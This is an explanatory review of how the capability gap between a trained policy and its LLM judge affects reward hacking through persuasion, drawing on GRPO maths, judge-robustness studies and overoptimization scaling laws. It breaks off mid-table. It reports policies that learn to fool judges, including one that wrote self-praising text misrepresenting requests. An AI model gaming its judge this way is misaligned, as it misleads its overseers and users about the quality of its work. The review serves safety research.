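# How the capability gap between a policy and its judge affects persuasion of the judge

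## How a model judge can be persuaded, and what a capability gap is

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. They first fit the model to a very large body of existing text. In the second phase, called post-training, the model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Post-training that works this way is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. The source of the reward strongly affects what the policy learns.

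A program can check some tasks exactly, by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or by running code against unit tests, which are short programs that try the code on known inputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) lists cases where such checks aren't available: proofs, partial credit for an unfinished attempt, and open-ended answers. An explanation or a recommendation rarely has one correct form, as *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) points out, and it can be accurate but badly organised. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) adds summaries of long documents and choices between competing values. It turns to a model's verdict in these cases because there are no correct labels, which a developer would otherwise use.

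A second model, the judge, reads each answer and supplies the reward. The judge is usually reference-free, meaning it sees the question and the proposed answer but no correct answer to compare with. Leading developers already train this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it scores easy-to-check tasks with simple rules or test cases and the rest with a model judge that follows a rubric (a written list of criteria). The policy itself serves as this judge, and its judging improves in the same training run. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the Kimi K3 model learned from a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. Most experiments in this field use a simpler setup, with a separate judge that stays frozen while the policy changes.

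### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The most common algorithm in these experiments is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps. The policy writes several answers to the same question. The judge, or whatever else supplies the reward, scores each one. The algorithm then compares every score with the others in the group, computing

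advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation,

and finally it changes the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less so.

In an invented example, a judge grades a group of eight answers, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The judge accepts five, two of them wrong. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. The update therefore pushes the policy towards the two wrong answers with the same weight per answer as the three right ones. Whatever the two wrong answers have in common (a confident tone, perhaps, or a line claiming to have checked the result) becomes a little more frequent in the next round of answers.

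Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic rewards, conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. The problem isn't specific to GRPO. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, note that with yes-or-no rewards, training maximises the probability that an answer is accepted, whether or not it is correct. A judge may also write comments on an answer, including well-founded doubts, but in the standard procedure the policy receives only the final score.

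Persuading the judge means getting it to accept a wrong answer through how the answer is written or argued. The policy doesn't need to intend to deceive the judge, or even have any representation of it. It can drift into persuasive errors because small, accidental differences in wording earned more reward. When this drift raises the reward without improving the real quality of the answers, it is usually called reward hacking.

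### What the acceptance rate hides

Two rates describe the accuracy of a judge that answers yes or no. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The false negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, is one minus the true positive rate. The true and false positive rates mean little alone, since a judge that accepts every answer has a perfect true positive rate.

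Accepted answers come from two pools, the correct and the wrong, so

acceptance = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate.

Now replace the true positive rate with 1 − false negative rate. The first term becomes accuracy − accuracy × false negative rate, and moving the plain "accuracy" to the left-hand side gives

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate.

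In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) uses this form for judges that supply rewards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the underlying relation to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

The first term on the right is the credit the judge gives to wrong answers, and the second is the credit it withholds from correct ones. The two can cancel, so the acceptance rate may happen to match the accuracy even though the judge makes both kinds of mistake.

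Suppose a policy answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. At the start, the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, 54 in all. After some training, the policy still gets 40 right and the judge still accepts 36 of them, but the judge now accepts 48 of the 60 wrong answers, or 80%.

| | Before training | After training |
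|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Acceptance − accuracy | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 67% | 43% |

The reward has risen steeply, from 0.54 to 0.84, without any real improvement. A user who relies on the judge's approval is worse off, because the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen from two-thirds to less than half.

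The size of the overstatement depends on the policy as well as the judge. With the starting error rates, acceptance exceeds accuracy only when accuracy is below 0.75, and above that the judge understates accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this crossover with the same two rates. With the later rates, the crossover rises to about 0.89. The overstatement can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because only wrong answers can inflate the acceptance rate. The same judge can therefore look safe in an experiment with a strong solver and dangerous in one with a weak solver, even if it is equally likely to accept any given wrong answer in both. The false positive rate is a better guide to persuasion because it excludes correct answers.

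A frozen judge's false positive rate can change because the wrong answers it grades change. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers that stop at the result and 80% of those that end with a claim that the result was verified. Before training, 10 of the 60 wrong answers include this claim. The judge accepts 8 of those and 10 of the other 50, which makes the 18 in the example. Once all 60 include the claim, it accepts 48.

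In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors of this kind systematic because they depend on features of the question or the answer, which a policy can learn to produce. Random errors don't depend on these features, so the policy can't learn to cause them, and the false positive rate stays constant through training. Rad and colleagues show mathematically that when errors are random, the push towards correct answers is proportional to the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. As long as that difference is above zero, noise in the judge slows learning but doesn't reverse it.

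In the example, the difference shrinks from 0.60 to 0.10, so the judge still prefers correct answers, but only slightly. Turning a plain wrong answer into a correct one raises its chance of acceptance from 0.20 to 0.90. Adding the line about verification raises it from 0.20 to 0.80 and is far easier to learn. Once the policy has learned to add the line, solving the problem raises the chance of acceptance by only another 0.10.

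Accuracy can also fall while the judge accepts more answers. Moya and colleagues give the condition for this when the judge never rejects a correct answer. If p is the share of answers the judge accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, accuracy equals p × (1 − q). Training raises p, which increases accuracy, but it may also raise q, which reduces accuracy. Accuracy falls when p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises.

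The training record can't show whether the answers a judge accepts are right or wrong, because the judge's verdicts would be the same in either case. Researchers therefore need a gold-standard measure, a check that plays no part in training. This is why many experiments on judges use mathematics, where answers can be checked without a judge. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, have an answer key for every problem and use it only to measure the effect of training on the judge's reward. Where there is no answer key, researchers may have to use a stronger judge as the gold standard, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, but that judge might also be persuadable.

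### What "capability" can mean

"Capable" can mean at least six things, and the results of a study that measures one of them may not apply to the others. This complicates the natural expectation that a more capable judge is harder to persuade and a more capable policy is better at persuading.

The crudest measure of capability is parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the model. It is easy to look up and tends to rise with ability within a model family, but a newer small model can match an older large one. A more direct measure is solving skill, the number of questions the model answers correctly. Judging skill is a third measure. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes a solver, which produces a solution, from a verifier, which reads a problem and a solution and returns yes or no. One model can fill both roles but do better in one than the other. Finding two factors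 of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. It is much less obvious that checking an essay or a long proof is easier than writing one. *Variation in Verification* (2025) measures solving and judging skill separately and plots one against the other.

A common measure of judging skill is the AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike the false positive rate, the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for accepting an answer, so a judge can't raise it just by being stricter. But it does depend on whose answers the judge is reading. In the invented example, the judge got worse at telling right from wrong even though the judge itself didn't change, so any claim about "the judge's accuracy" has to specify when it was measured. An AUC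 measured before training can serve as a prediction, while one measured afterwards partly reflects the damage training has already done.

Skill at arguing is the ability to get a judge to accept an answer, and a fair measurement of it holds the answer's correctness fixed. It is mostly a skill of the policy, or of the models that argue before a judge in a debate. The policy in the example became much better at arguing but no better at solving problems. A gap in arguing skill can therefore open during training between two models that started out equal.

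Access to information is separate from ability, though the two are easy to confuse. A few lines of code that compare an answer with the answer key will reject wrong answers that a very large judge without the key accepts. In some debate experiments, the debaters have read a text that the judge has not. In others, everyone sees the same material, but the policy still reasons in private. Kenton and colleagues' policy, for example, reasons at length before answering, and the judge sees only the answer.

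The last of the six is reasoning length, which is how much reasoning a model writes out before it gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues use judges from the Qwen3 family, which can either return a score at once or work through the answer first, so that reasoning and size vary separately. A small judge that is allowed to reason at length may be better at judging than the policy, even though it has fewer parameters.

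In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, size and solving skill initially favour different models. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is smaller than the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, but it solves about two thirds of the maths problems, slightly more than the policy does at the start of training. A little training then puts the policy ahead on solving too. The researchers had counted on this, having chosen a policy with more latent ability than it showed at first. It is therefore fair to describe the judge as weaker than the policy, except in solving skill at the start.

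### The gap or the judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes two hypotheses about persuasion. The gap account holds that the capability gap determines how badly a policy fools its judge. Kenton and colleagues express this view when they write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". On the judge account, the outcome depends mainly on the judge's own accuracy, and the policy's lead over the judge adds little.

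It is hard to tell whether persuasion depends on the capability gap or on the judge's own accuracy, because using a better judge with the same policy raises the judge's accuracy and narrows the gap at the same time. If persuasion then declines, the result fits both hypotheses. Separating them requires an experiment that crosses several policies with several judges. Suppose an experiment trains a weak and a strong policy, each against a weak and a strong judge, and the gap between the strong policy and the strong judge equals the gap between the weak policy and the weak judge. If the gap determines persuasion, the judges in these two equal-gap pairings should make errors at about the same rate, and each judge should do worse against the strong policy than against the weak one. If the judge's own accuracy determines persuasion, the strong judge should do better than the weak one against both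 policies, by a similar margin. Both factors could also matter, or the gap might matter only above some size.

The answer matters for a plan that Kenton and colleagues regard as a natural course for AI development, in which each generation of models judges the training of the next. The judge is then always one generation behind the policy. Under the gap hypothesis, its weakness persists for as long as the capability gap between generations stays the same size. Under the other hypothesis, the problem eases as judges improve, at least on tasks of fixed difficulty. But developers tend to give stronger policies harder tasks, on which judges are less accurate, so each new judge could face the same problem even if the gap itself has no effect.

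Neither hypothesis settles whether better judges accept fewer wrong answers or just different ones. A weak judge might accept a solution whose final figure contradicts its working. A better judge would reject that solution but might accept one whose calculations are correct but start from a misreading of one condition of the problem. Both count equally toward the false positive rate. During training, the only errors that earn the policy reward are the ones its judge misses, and with a better judge, those may be errors that a human reader misses too. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers have to record both how often the judge accepts wrong answers and which other judges or people would have caught them.

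## Judges and persuaders of different strength, without training

The simplest way to compare judges is to test them without training any models. Researchers give several judges the same persuasive text, or give one judge text from several persuaders, and count the errors. These tests take little compute, so they can cover many more models than training experiments do.

### Varying the judge

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested 14 judges on wrong solutions to maths problems. The problems came from six collections, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college level. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes, and people checked the results. Each judge scored every solution from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive wording. The seven kinds of appeal included claims that an expert had validated the solution or that the judge had approved similar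 reasoning before. None of them changed the mathematics, so a fair judge would give the same score each time.

Scores rose by up to 8%. That figure is the average for one appeal on one collection, and it belongs to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge in the test. Averaging over all 42 combinations of appeal and collection gives much smaller changes for the four judges with the most detailed results:

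| Judge | Average score without persuasion | Combinations in which the score rose | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.15 | 34 of 42 | +2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.51 | 40 of 42 | +1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.38 | 30 of 42 | +1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 14 of 42 | −0.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that size gives little protection. Among their other judges, persuasion worked more often on Llama 3.1 70B than on the 8B version, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. The scores in their table are more favorable to capable judges. GPT-4o often gave lower scores when persuasive text was added, and its scores fell on all six collections when a solution claimed that most people agreed with it. Even its highest average score with persuasion, 3.34, was below GPT-3.5 Turbo's lowest average without persuasion, 3.88. The judges differed far more in how harshly they marked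 errors than in how they reacted to the wording.

The researchers tested step-by-step reasoning in only one case, asking Qwen 2.5 14B to reason before scoring. Score inflation tended to grow, because the judge worked the persuasive claims into its justification. Combining two persuasive appeals raised this judge's scores by as much as 10.6%.

Every solution in the main experiment was wrong, so the scores can't show whether persuasion made the judges worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. If the same wording raised the scores of correct solutions just as much, the AUC wouldn't change.

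*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, a second copy argued forcefully for a wrong one, and a third chose between them and rated its own confidence. The five models tested had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the limit for each answer ranged from 30 to 300 words.

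Their main measure is the judge's total confidence in its wrong choices divided by its total confidence in all its choices. Suppose a judge picks the false answer on 3 of 10 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on those three and 0.6 on the other seven. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its confidence-weighted error rate is 2.7 ÷ 6.9, or 39%.

The weighted rate didn't fall steadily with model size. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, kept a comparatively low rate as answers grew longer, but was still fairly confident when it was wrong. Mistral 7B did worse once answers went past about 120 words.

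We can learn little about judges alone from this design, because a larger judge always faced an equally large persuader. The capability gap therefore stayed near zero while ability rose. The two accounts from the previous section predict different results in this case. Errors should fall with size if the judge's own accuracy decides the outcome, and stay level if only the gap does. Five models from five different families are too few to tell which happened.

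### Varying the persuader

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, varied the persuader as well. They used consultancy, a protocol in which one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides, in this case whether a claim about COVID-19 or the climate was true. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, could cite sources that the judge hadn't read, and had instructions to put winning ahead of honesty.

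The two judges were GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both became more accurate when a consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant and worse with a weaker one, whereas the two consultants had about the same effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

With GPT-4o as the consultant, Qwen2.5-7B judged about 52% of the COVID-19 claims correctly. A judge would get 50% by always agreeing with the consultant or by guessing, but guessing wouldn't explain why Qwen's accuracy depended so much on which side the consultant took.

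A better judge can be more sensitive to the quality of an argument because it can recognise quality. Suppose two judges know nothing about a question except what the consultant argues. The first can't tell strong arguments from weak ones and agrees with 70% of either kind. The second agrees with 90% of strong arguments and 50% of weak ones. If three quarters of true answers and one quarter of false ones come with a strong argument, the first judge accepts 70% of both true and false answers, which is no better than guessing. The second accepts 80% of true answers and 60% of false ones.

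Now suppose a persuader can write a strong argument for any false answer. The second judge would then accept 90% of the false answers, and the first still only 70%. Sensitivity to arguments helps a judge only while strong arguments are easier to write for true answers than for false ones. This example leaves out that a capable judge may already know the answer, or may find the false step in an argument that looks strong to others. Both protections weaken as the questions get harder.

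Persuasion can also both help and harm human judges. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges corrected 75% of their initially wrong answers after hearing from a correct consultant, but abandoned about half of their initially correct answers after hearing from a wrong one.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how sensitive judges were to the advocates' skill in 20 judge set-ups. Four models of different skill acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides of 15 court cases on which senior judges had disagreed. In each trial, the judge read the facts and one argument per side, each from a different advocate. Sides were assigned at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would favour each advocate half the time. The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When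 the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

Large commercial judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were near the bottom of that range, with the stronger advocate winning 60% to 63% of the time. For large open-weight judges, the figure was 64% to 70%. Reasoning increased the stronger advocate's share of wins with small commercial judges, from about 65% to 70% in the case of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But with large commercial judges, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share in five of six comparisons.

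A low share is ambiguous, as Suttle and Lillis point out. The judge may have formed its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell the arguments apart and rely on something irrelevant, such as which came first. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning looked as steady as the large commercial judges, at 59%. It became more sensitive with more reasoning, which suggests that it had looked steady because it wasn't following the arguments.

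The persuader's skill may have little effect on judges too weak to follow an argument, more on judges that can follow it but have no firm view of their own, and less on judges that can work out an answer themselves. This pattern would fit all these results. The court cases have no agreed right answer, so they can't show which of these judges is most accurate.

### Ordinary answers from stronger models

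A stronger model's mistakes might be harder to spot even when nobody has asked it to persuade. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judge models with extra training in judging. Nine other models answered hard maths problems. The four weak ones solved 17% to 26% on a single attempt, and the five strong ones solved 42% to 50%. The judge then saw pairs of answers from the same model, one correct and one wrong, and had to pick the correct one. This task is close to what the AUC measures.

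The researchers trained three models as judges, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion, using three training recipes for each. All nine judges trained on weak models' answers were less accurate on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Size made no consistent difference, as the largest judge had both the smallest and the largest drop, depending on the recipe. Judges trained on strong models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on weak models' answers.

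The capability gap does not seem to fully explain the drop, because Singh and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Eight of the nine judges that had learned from strong models' answers were less accurate on weak models' answers. If the only problem were that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, these judges should have found the weak models' answers easier.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. Assume that unfamiliar answers cost a judge u points in either direction, and that strong models' answers are d points harder to judge. The average loss was 3.6 points when judges moved from weak to strong answers and 1.6 points when they moved the other way, so

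u + d = 3.6 and u − d = 1.6,

which gives u = 2.6 and d = 1.0. On this estimate, unfamiliarity accounts for over two thirds of the drop. A frozen judge could therefore lose accuracy as a policy's answers change in style, even if the policy gets no better at solving or arguing. Further training on strong models' answers reduced the loss for all three judges in which the researchers tried it.

New questions often reduced judges' performance more than new answerers did. Most judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen than on fresh answers to questions from their training, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest judge had the biggest drop under each recipe.

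### Pushback after the verdict

In 2026, several groups tested whether a judge keeps its verdict when someone disputes it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tests nine frontier judges on tasks such as deciding whether a response is safe or whether a machine wrote a text. Some challenges follow a script for up to ten turns. In the hardest version, a persuader model reads the conversation so far and tailors each message to the judge's last reply.

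Judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pressure and 62% to 91% under tailored pressure. The second range is higher partly because a verdict counted as changed if any of three persuaders succeeded. The researchers also chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one of the tasks, the share of verdicts changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower under scripted pressure but about the same under tailored pressure.

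The next table gives the average share of verdicts that each judge kept across all types of pressure.

| Judge | Reasoning before the verdict | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | on | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | on | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 70% |
| Grok 4.1 | off | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 51% |
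| GPT-5 | off | 42% |

Whether a judge used reasoning predicts this order better than its general capability does. The three steadiest judges were the only three that used reasoning. In the closest comparison, between two versions of Grok 4.1, the one with reasoning kept 16 points more of its verdicts. General capability doesn't explain the order, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was no steadier than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus was level with Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5.4 kept fewer verdicts than GPT-5.2.

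*Jagged Judges* also has results for persuaders facing copies of themselves, where the capability gap is zero by most measures. Claude Opus changed 70% of its copy's verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 69%, but Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed only 19%, a difference the gap can't explain. The same Grok persuader changed 55% of the verdicts of the version without reasoning, which again suggests that reasoning makes a judge less likely to change its verdicts under pushback.

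Where the tasks had correct labels, 56% to 63% of verdict changes under scripted pressure and 70% under tailored pressure moved away from the correct label. This doesn't necessarily mean that judges find false arguments more convincing, as *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) shows. Dutta and Moharir asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between pairs of answers, then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. These challenges reversed 49% of verdicts, while neutral requests to reconsider changed none.

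Where human preferences were available as a standard, the judges reversed 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones. But 68% of the first verdicts were right, so every 100 verdicts led to about 31 harmful reversals and 17 helpful ones, which means 64% of the reversals did harm. A more accurate judge starts with more right verdicts, so a larger share of its reversals can be harmful even if it is no easier to persuade.

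The effects were consistent across both judges, with no sign that the more capable one resisted persuasion better. The reversal rate also depends on the test design. It fell to 19% when Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's first verdict.

The type of pushback can change which models look steady. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven frontier models on moral questions, as answerers rather than judges. They challenged the models' answers either by stating the opposite opinion or by disputing the answer without offering an opinion. The models' steadiness rankings under the two types of challenge had a correlation of about zero. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed answers by 38 points, while a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute had the larger effect, raising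 the rate by 22 points, compared with 13 for the opposing opinion.

Models can also change their answers through different processes. Huang and Zhang found that, on arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written working. Counting reversals makes both look like the same weakness.

Also, in ordinary training nobody pushes back after the judge gives its score. A judge that gives way in conversation may still be hard to fool on first reading, and the reverse is also possible.

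### Why a fixed persuader can mislead

In all these tests, the persuader learns nothing lasting from the judge's mistakes. Even the tailored persuader in *Jagged Judges* adapts only within one conversation. The tests therefore measure how often a judge accepts the kinds of error that the persuader already produces. Training the persuader can change those kinds of error, and so can change which judge accepts errors more often.

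Suppose judge A accepts 80% of wrong answers that have a certain feature and 5% of those that don't, and the feature appears in one wrong answer in 500. Judge B accepts 15% of wrong answers, with or without the feature. On a fixed test, judge A's false positive rate would be 5.15% and judge B's would be 15%, so judge A would look about three times as good. If a policy learned to put the feature in every wrong answer, judge A would accept 80% of them, while judge B would still accept 15%.

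A policy could come across the feature quickly. If it writes eight wrong answers to each question, the feature appears about once every 63 questions, and each time the answer containing it has a good chance of earning a reward that the other wrong answers to that question don't. A fixed test with a few hundred wrong answers might include the feature once or not at all.

Low scores for clumsy persuasion are therefore weak evidence of safety. GPT-4o marked solutions down when they claimed that most people agreed with them. A policy trained against GPT-4o would get less reward for that claim, so it would tend to drop it and keep any wording that still persuaded the judge. But training won't necessarily amplify a weakness found in a fixed test, because the policy has to produce answers that exploit it often enough to learn from them.

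## Training against larger judges and judges that reason

Training experiments can show which of a judge's errors a policy learns to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its judges were reward models, which are language models adapted to output a score instead of text. Because human ratings are expensive, a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people, and its scores counted as the true quality of an answer. The researchers had this model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used the comparisons to train smaller reward models to imitate it. Each smaller model then judged a policy with 1.2 billion parameters. These judges ranged from 3 million parameters, one four-hundredth as many as the policy, to 3 billion.

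### How far training can go before quality falls

As training went on, the judge's score kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured how far the policy had moved using the KL divergence, which is zero before training and grows as the policy's answers become less like its original ones. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold-standard score in reinforcement learning closely follows

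gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

The researchers also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The formula for that method is d × (α − β × d).

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly quality improves early on, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Gao and colleagues think β comes mostly from answers unlike those the judge was trained on, which it scores less reliably.

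Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for judges of every size, while β fell smoothly as judges grew. Even a small fall in β can raise the peak gold score substantially and let the policy move further before reaching it. The formula puts the peak where log d = α/β − 1, and the gold score there is β × d. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a distance of 4.5. A larger judge therefore lets the policy improve for longer, but as long as β is above zero, the formula still predicts an eventual decline, with the gold score returning to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

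Size may matter mainly because it makes judges more accurate. Gao and colleagues also varied how many comparisons each judge was trained on. They found weak evidence that judges with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

The policy's size made little difference to how much it exploited the judge. The researchers trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a judge with only 12 million. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from training. But its gold-standard score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the judge overstated the quality of both policies by almost the same amount. If the capability gap determined how much a policy exploits its judge, the policy 500 times the judge's size should have exploited it more than the one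 100 times its size. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also warn that their policies weren't capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for policies that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits results from methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length.

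### Larger judges in later experiments

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of reasoning models, describes training a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. Here too, the policy raised its reward partly by writing longer answers when the judge was small, at 7 billion parameters, and its benchmark results were much worse once the scoring corrected for style. With a 72-billion-parameter judge, answer length stayed much more stable. Accuracy on a set of competition maths problems was also about 3% higher, although programming results differed by less than 1%.

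*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GPT-4o mini with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as training judges that grade medical and scientific answers against a rubric. A panel of stronger judges then reviewed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit during training. With GPT-4o mini, the reward rose steeply while the panel's assessment improved much less and levelled off. The panel rejected a smaller share of the new credits when gpt-oss-120b was the judge, but that share remained significant throughout training.

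In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose between them, and training made the chosen story more likely. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

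The policies' Elo ratings, a scoring system used in chess, are based on the gold standard's preferences. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points in the policy's rating, enough to win 69% of comparisons against the lower-rated policy. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1,467 points over its five best checkpoints when trained against a judge of its own size, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

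According to Wang, a 2025 version of this work found that judge size was the most decisive factor. The 2026 version calls it only "a major driver", and in its results, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, a larger gain than for doubling the judge's size. But a larger policy may simply be a better writer, so its higher rating is weak evidence about persuasion.

The step at which the gold-standard rating started to fall is a more useful measure. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the rating peaked at around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for the 4-billion policy. The two smaller policies were still near their best when the runs ended at about step 460. The gap hypothesis predicts this pattern, which differs from Gao and colleagues' result. But with a judge of the same size that didn't reason, the 8-billion policy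 peaked at step 450 and the 4-billion policy at step 420. Each combination had only one training run, so the 8-billion policy's early peak with the reasoning judge may be a peculiarity of that judge or even of that run.

### Larger judges without reasoning

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of judges that reason with judges that don't. Their gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of user requests from 0 to 9, with rules for instruction-following, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges, using about 164,000 examples to teach them to predict these scores. They then used the judges to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. During policy training, gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate test requests.

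Judges that output a score without reasoning all failed in the same way. Most policies eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then dropped sharply. A larger judge generally delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, as Gao and colleagues' curves would suggest. But the drop still occurred with the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than any of the policies.

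Two common remedies also failed. One was a KL divergence penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The other was to give the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b for each request. The rubrics made the judge's scores on ordinary answers more accurate, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

### Judges that learned to reason

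The reasoning judges first learned, through distillation, to reproduce both the scores and the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them more the closer their scores were to the gold standard's. This second stage mostly fixed formatting, reducing the share of malformed outputs, such as those that repeated themselves endlessly, from 5–10% to under 1%.

When policies were trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold-standard scores never dropped. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Reasoning had apparently solved the problem, according to the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

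Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The model no longer did what users asked, and instead consistently wrote text that misrepresented the request and praised its own response. The judge's instructions already contained safeguards against manipulation, because earlier trials had produced similar text. The researchers rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to target this pattern, but that judge still gave the answers high scores.

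The text also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment, when it served as the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. Arena-Hard uses different requests, and its judge chooses between each answer and one from a fixed baseline model instead of giving a score. Liu and colleagues trained a second Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. The table compares both policies with some leading models of 2025.

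| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
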